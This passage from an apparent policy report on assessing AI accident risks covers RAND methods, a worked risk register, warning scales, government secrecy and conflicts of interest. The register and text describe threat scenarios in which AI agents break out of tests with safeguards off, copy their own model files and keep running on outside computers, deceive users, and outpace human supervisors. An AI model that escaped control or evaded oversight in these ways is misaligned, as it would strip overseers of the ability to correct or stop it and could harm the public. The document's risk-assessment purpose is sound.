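DHS asked RAND to work on that problem in 2016. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) sets out a method for assessing natural hazards and threats together. It was meant partly to answer GAO's criticisms of the department's 2010 and 2014 strategic reviews. RAND wanted officials to describe every hazard consistently, with steps clear enough for somebody else to repeat. The method produces summary sheets on the threats and hazards, which officials use to discuss priorities.

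Deliberative ranking, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to compare health and environmental risks, also uses sheets of this kind. Analysts describe each risk under the same headings, such as deaths, costs and scientific uncertainty. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and rank them again. They don't have to agree on the dollar value of a life first, although those who care more about deaths than costs will rank the risks differently from those who don't.

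Officials could compare a sheet for the blackout with one for an ice storm that cuts off power to ten times as many people for a week. The storm is worse on deaths, cost and duration, but engineers know it is over once it has passed. After the blackout, the company and any others using the same agent could not safely restart it until they knew what had gone wrong. Officials might want to spend more on investigating the blackout and more on generators for the storm.

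The method cannot make up for missing knowledge. An analyst can fill in most of the sheet for an ice storm from past weather, but several entries for the blackout would be guesses. Cybersecurity specialists will also probably rank the risks differently from flood planners, and running the exercise with both groups would at least show how much their rankings differ.

RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies covers what happens after something has gone wrong. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control, which warning signs are best or how safeguards interact with those capabilities. They ask governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Their other recommendations concern when to escalate and how to contain the harm.

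An assessment of the blackout along these lines would start with who could detect it. Operators would see lines disconnecting, but they might blame the weather and never open the log containing the evidence against the agent. A clear threshold for suspending the agent would help, such as two main lines opening without a matching work order. Suspending it would prevent further mistakes but would not restore the power, so containment also depends on engineers who can run the grid by hand. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and other traditional defences may be insufficient, and in this case they would be nearly useless because the agent is an authorised user.

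They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and they want developers to hold regular exercises. They also call for validated **safety cases**, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In all three versions of the accident, a safety case for the relay agent would have to include proof that staff can restore power without the agent.

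### A worked register

The register below is a worked example, not an official assessment. It contains the relay accident and seven scenarios from earlier sections. The confidence rating measures how well the evidence supports a serious version of each scenario, not how likely the worst case is. A serious version is one that kills at least one person, does $100 million of damage or leaves people unable to regain control.

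| Scenario | Trigger | Spread | Reasonable worst case | Persistence | Kind of evidence | Confidence | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disables part of a grid | Wrong records, or an ignored limit | Overloaded lines disconnect | Tens of millions without power for days, dozens of deaths | Days, if staff can work by hand | The 2003 blackout, incidents with agents | Medium | A drill in which staff restore power without the agent |
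| Shared model misleads hospitals | Faulty update | Many hospitals use the model | Thousands of deaths before anyone notices | Months to detect, hours to withdraw | CrowdStrike failure, theory | Medium | A count of hospitals that share a model |
| Trading programs cause a crash | Unusually large order | Programs react to each other | Markets close for days, a large broker fails | Minutes, if trading halts work | Official inquiries into older programs | High | A joint test of several firms' agents |
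| Agents in a test break into outside systems | Impossible task, safeguards off | Malicious code enters popular software | Hospitals and airlines disrupted for ten days, a few deaths | Days or weeks | Incidents and experiments in 2026 | High | Outside audits that find newer agents stay within limits |
| False warning of attack | AI misreads a sensor | A rival responds to the alert | Nuclear war, millions of deaths | Almost impossible to stop after launch | Cold War false alarms, crisis games | Low | Tests of how officers use AI advice under pressure |
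| Agents keep running on outside computers | Agent obtains its model's files | Copies steal money and rent computers | Billions stolen every year | Years, possibly permanent | Tests of separate skills | Low | Copies that survive for months in a controlled test |
| AI research outpaces its supervisors | People stop checking the work | Flaws pass to later models | Permanent loss of control, possibly extinction | Permanent | Mostly argument | Low | Data on how much of the research people still check |
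| People gradually lose influence | No single event | Competitors replace people with AI | People permanently lose their say over the future | Possibly permanent | Economic and historical argument | Low | Trends in wages and in decisions that people can reverse |

This report ranks the scenarios' worst cases first by permanent loss of human control, then by deaths, then by cost. It ranks likelihood by the chance that a serious version of each scenario happens within five years. These two rankings and the evidence ranking all rest on judgments that another assessor could dispute.

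| Scenario | Rank by worst case | Rank by likelihood | Rank by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research outpaces its supervisors | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| People gradually lose influence | 2 | Not ranked | 8 |
| False warning of attack | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Shared model misleads hospitals | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent disables part of a grid | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Agents in a test break into outside systems | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Trading programs cause a crash | 7 | 1 | 2 |
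| Agents keep running on outside computers | 8 | 5 | 6 |

An agency with money for three scenarios would choose an entirely different three if it ranked them by worst case rather than by likelihood. Trading crashes rank first by likelihood because Knight Capital's faulty software alone lost more than four times the $100 million threshold. Breaches during tests rank first by evidence because the evidence for them comes from actual AI agents, whereas the evidence on trading comes from older programs.

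The rankings by likelihood and by evidence are almost the same. This may be partly because common accidents leave more evidence. But assessors also tend to call a scenario unlikely when they have little evidence for it, and the evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked. The register therefore needs a separate column for confidence.

The hospital scenario ranks above the grid scenario in every column, so it stays ahead however officials weight the three columns. The scenario of agents on outside computers ranks last by worst case only because it kills nobody, and it would rank near the top by persistence.

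A single decision about the worst case can also change the ranking of scenarios. Suppose officials exclude permanent loss of control as too unlikely to be "reasonable", and decide that the worst plausible result of automated research is a company losing the use of its own data centres for a month. The automated research scenario would drop from first place to near the bottom, even though no facts about AI had changed. The register should therefore record what officials excluded and why.

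### Inflated threats and secret criteria

Security agencies may have reasons to exaggerate a danger, since a larger threat can justify a larger budget. A warning scale can also make a danger look larger than it is, even if no one exaggerates. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in production as well as in experiments, which by their own definitions puts the level at 2 or higher. They also write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". Both statements can be true, because a model may deceive a user while its operator can still switch it off. But an official who sees only "Level 2 and rising" will not learn that hard evidence of potential loss of control is still lacking.

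Warning levels based on the number of incidents will also tend to rise as people use more agents. If there are 10 incidents in 100,000 runs one year and 40 in a million the next, the count has quadrupled while the rate has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. An agency that adopts them should report both the count and the rate, and decide in advance what evidence would lower the level.

Secrecy makes exaggeration harder to detect. On 12 June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 30 June. Anthropic argued that the government was reacting to only a narrow way of bypassing its safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a "pickup game" in which the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August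 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria".

Some secrecy is justified, because a published account of how an agent could black out a region might help a saboteur do the same. Gottheimer also argues that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. RAND's homeland assessment is a compromise, with a public method and a restricted volume of summary sheets. For AI accidents, the government should probably publish more than that, because private companies would have to make most of the repairs, and an electricity company cannot correct a permission it does not know is dangerous. The government could publish the ratings and the reasons for them,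 and withhold the technical details of an attack.

### Agencies that rate their own tools

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly for intelligence and warfare, according to *AI* (2026), a monthly report by the law firm Mintz. The same agencies may now have to judge how dangerous AI is. An agency that has spent two years building its work around a model has a reason to give that model a lower danger rating, especially if a high one would force the agency to stop using it.

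The reform proposals only partly address this conflict. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions and require contractors to disclose known risks, but defence and intelligence agencies would help write the hazard scale. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a model before release. The NSA is itself an intelligence agency, and its reviews would focus on whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, not on accidents such as the blackout.

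The assessment should include these agencies because they know how the military uses AI and have access to classified systems, but an outside body should check their ratings. GAO did this for missile warnings in 1981, and it took the false alarms more seriously than the Senate investigation had. GAO could compare an agency's rating with the test results behind it and ask whether the agency would have given the same rating to a model it didn't use.

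### Harms without a date

Incident-based formats are bad at recording harm that has no clear beginning. People's gradual loss of influence ranks second in the register by worst case, but it has no likelihood rank because there is no specific event that can be dated. People setting budgets can easily treat that missing rank as a likelihood of zero.

Official and corporate methods share this weakness to different degrees. The proposed hazard scale would cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not an economy that slowly stops needing people. OpenAI's 2025 framework prioritized risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow and permanent loss of influence could meet the last condition but would probably not be measurable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* does better by listing social and structural risks as a separate group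 whose effects accumulate, though it finds that pressure is currently greatest in misuse, false information and critical systems.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. Their indicator for drift could detect changes in a model but not in the people around it. For example, an electricity company's engineers could forget how to run the grid by hand while its agent behaved perfectly for years.

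Reviewers can still measure part of this process. If the company has 12 engineers who can restore power without the agent, loses 3 of them each year and trains no replacements, it will have none after four years. If the register requires action when the number falls below 8, the company has to start training people after the second year, when it still has 6 engineers who could teach them. Setting this limit doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Such measures are harder to find for democracy or culture, where people disagree about what a loss of influence would look like.
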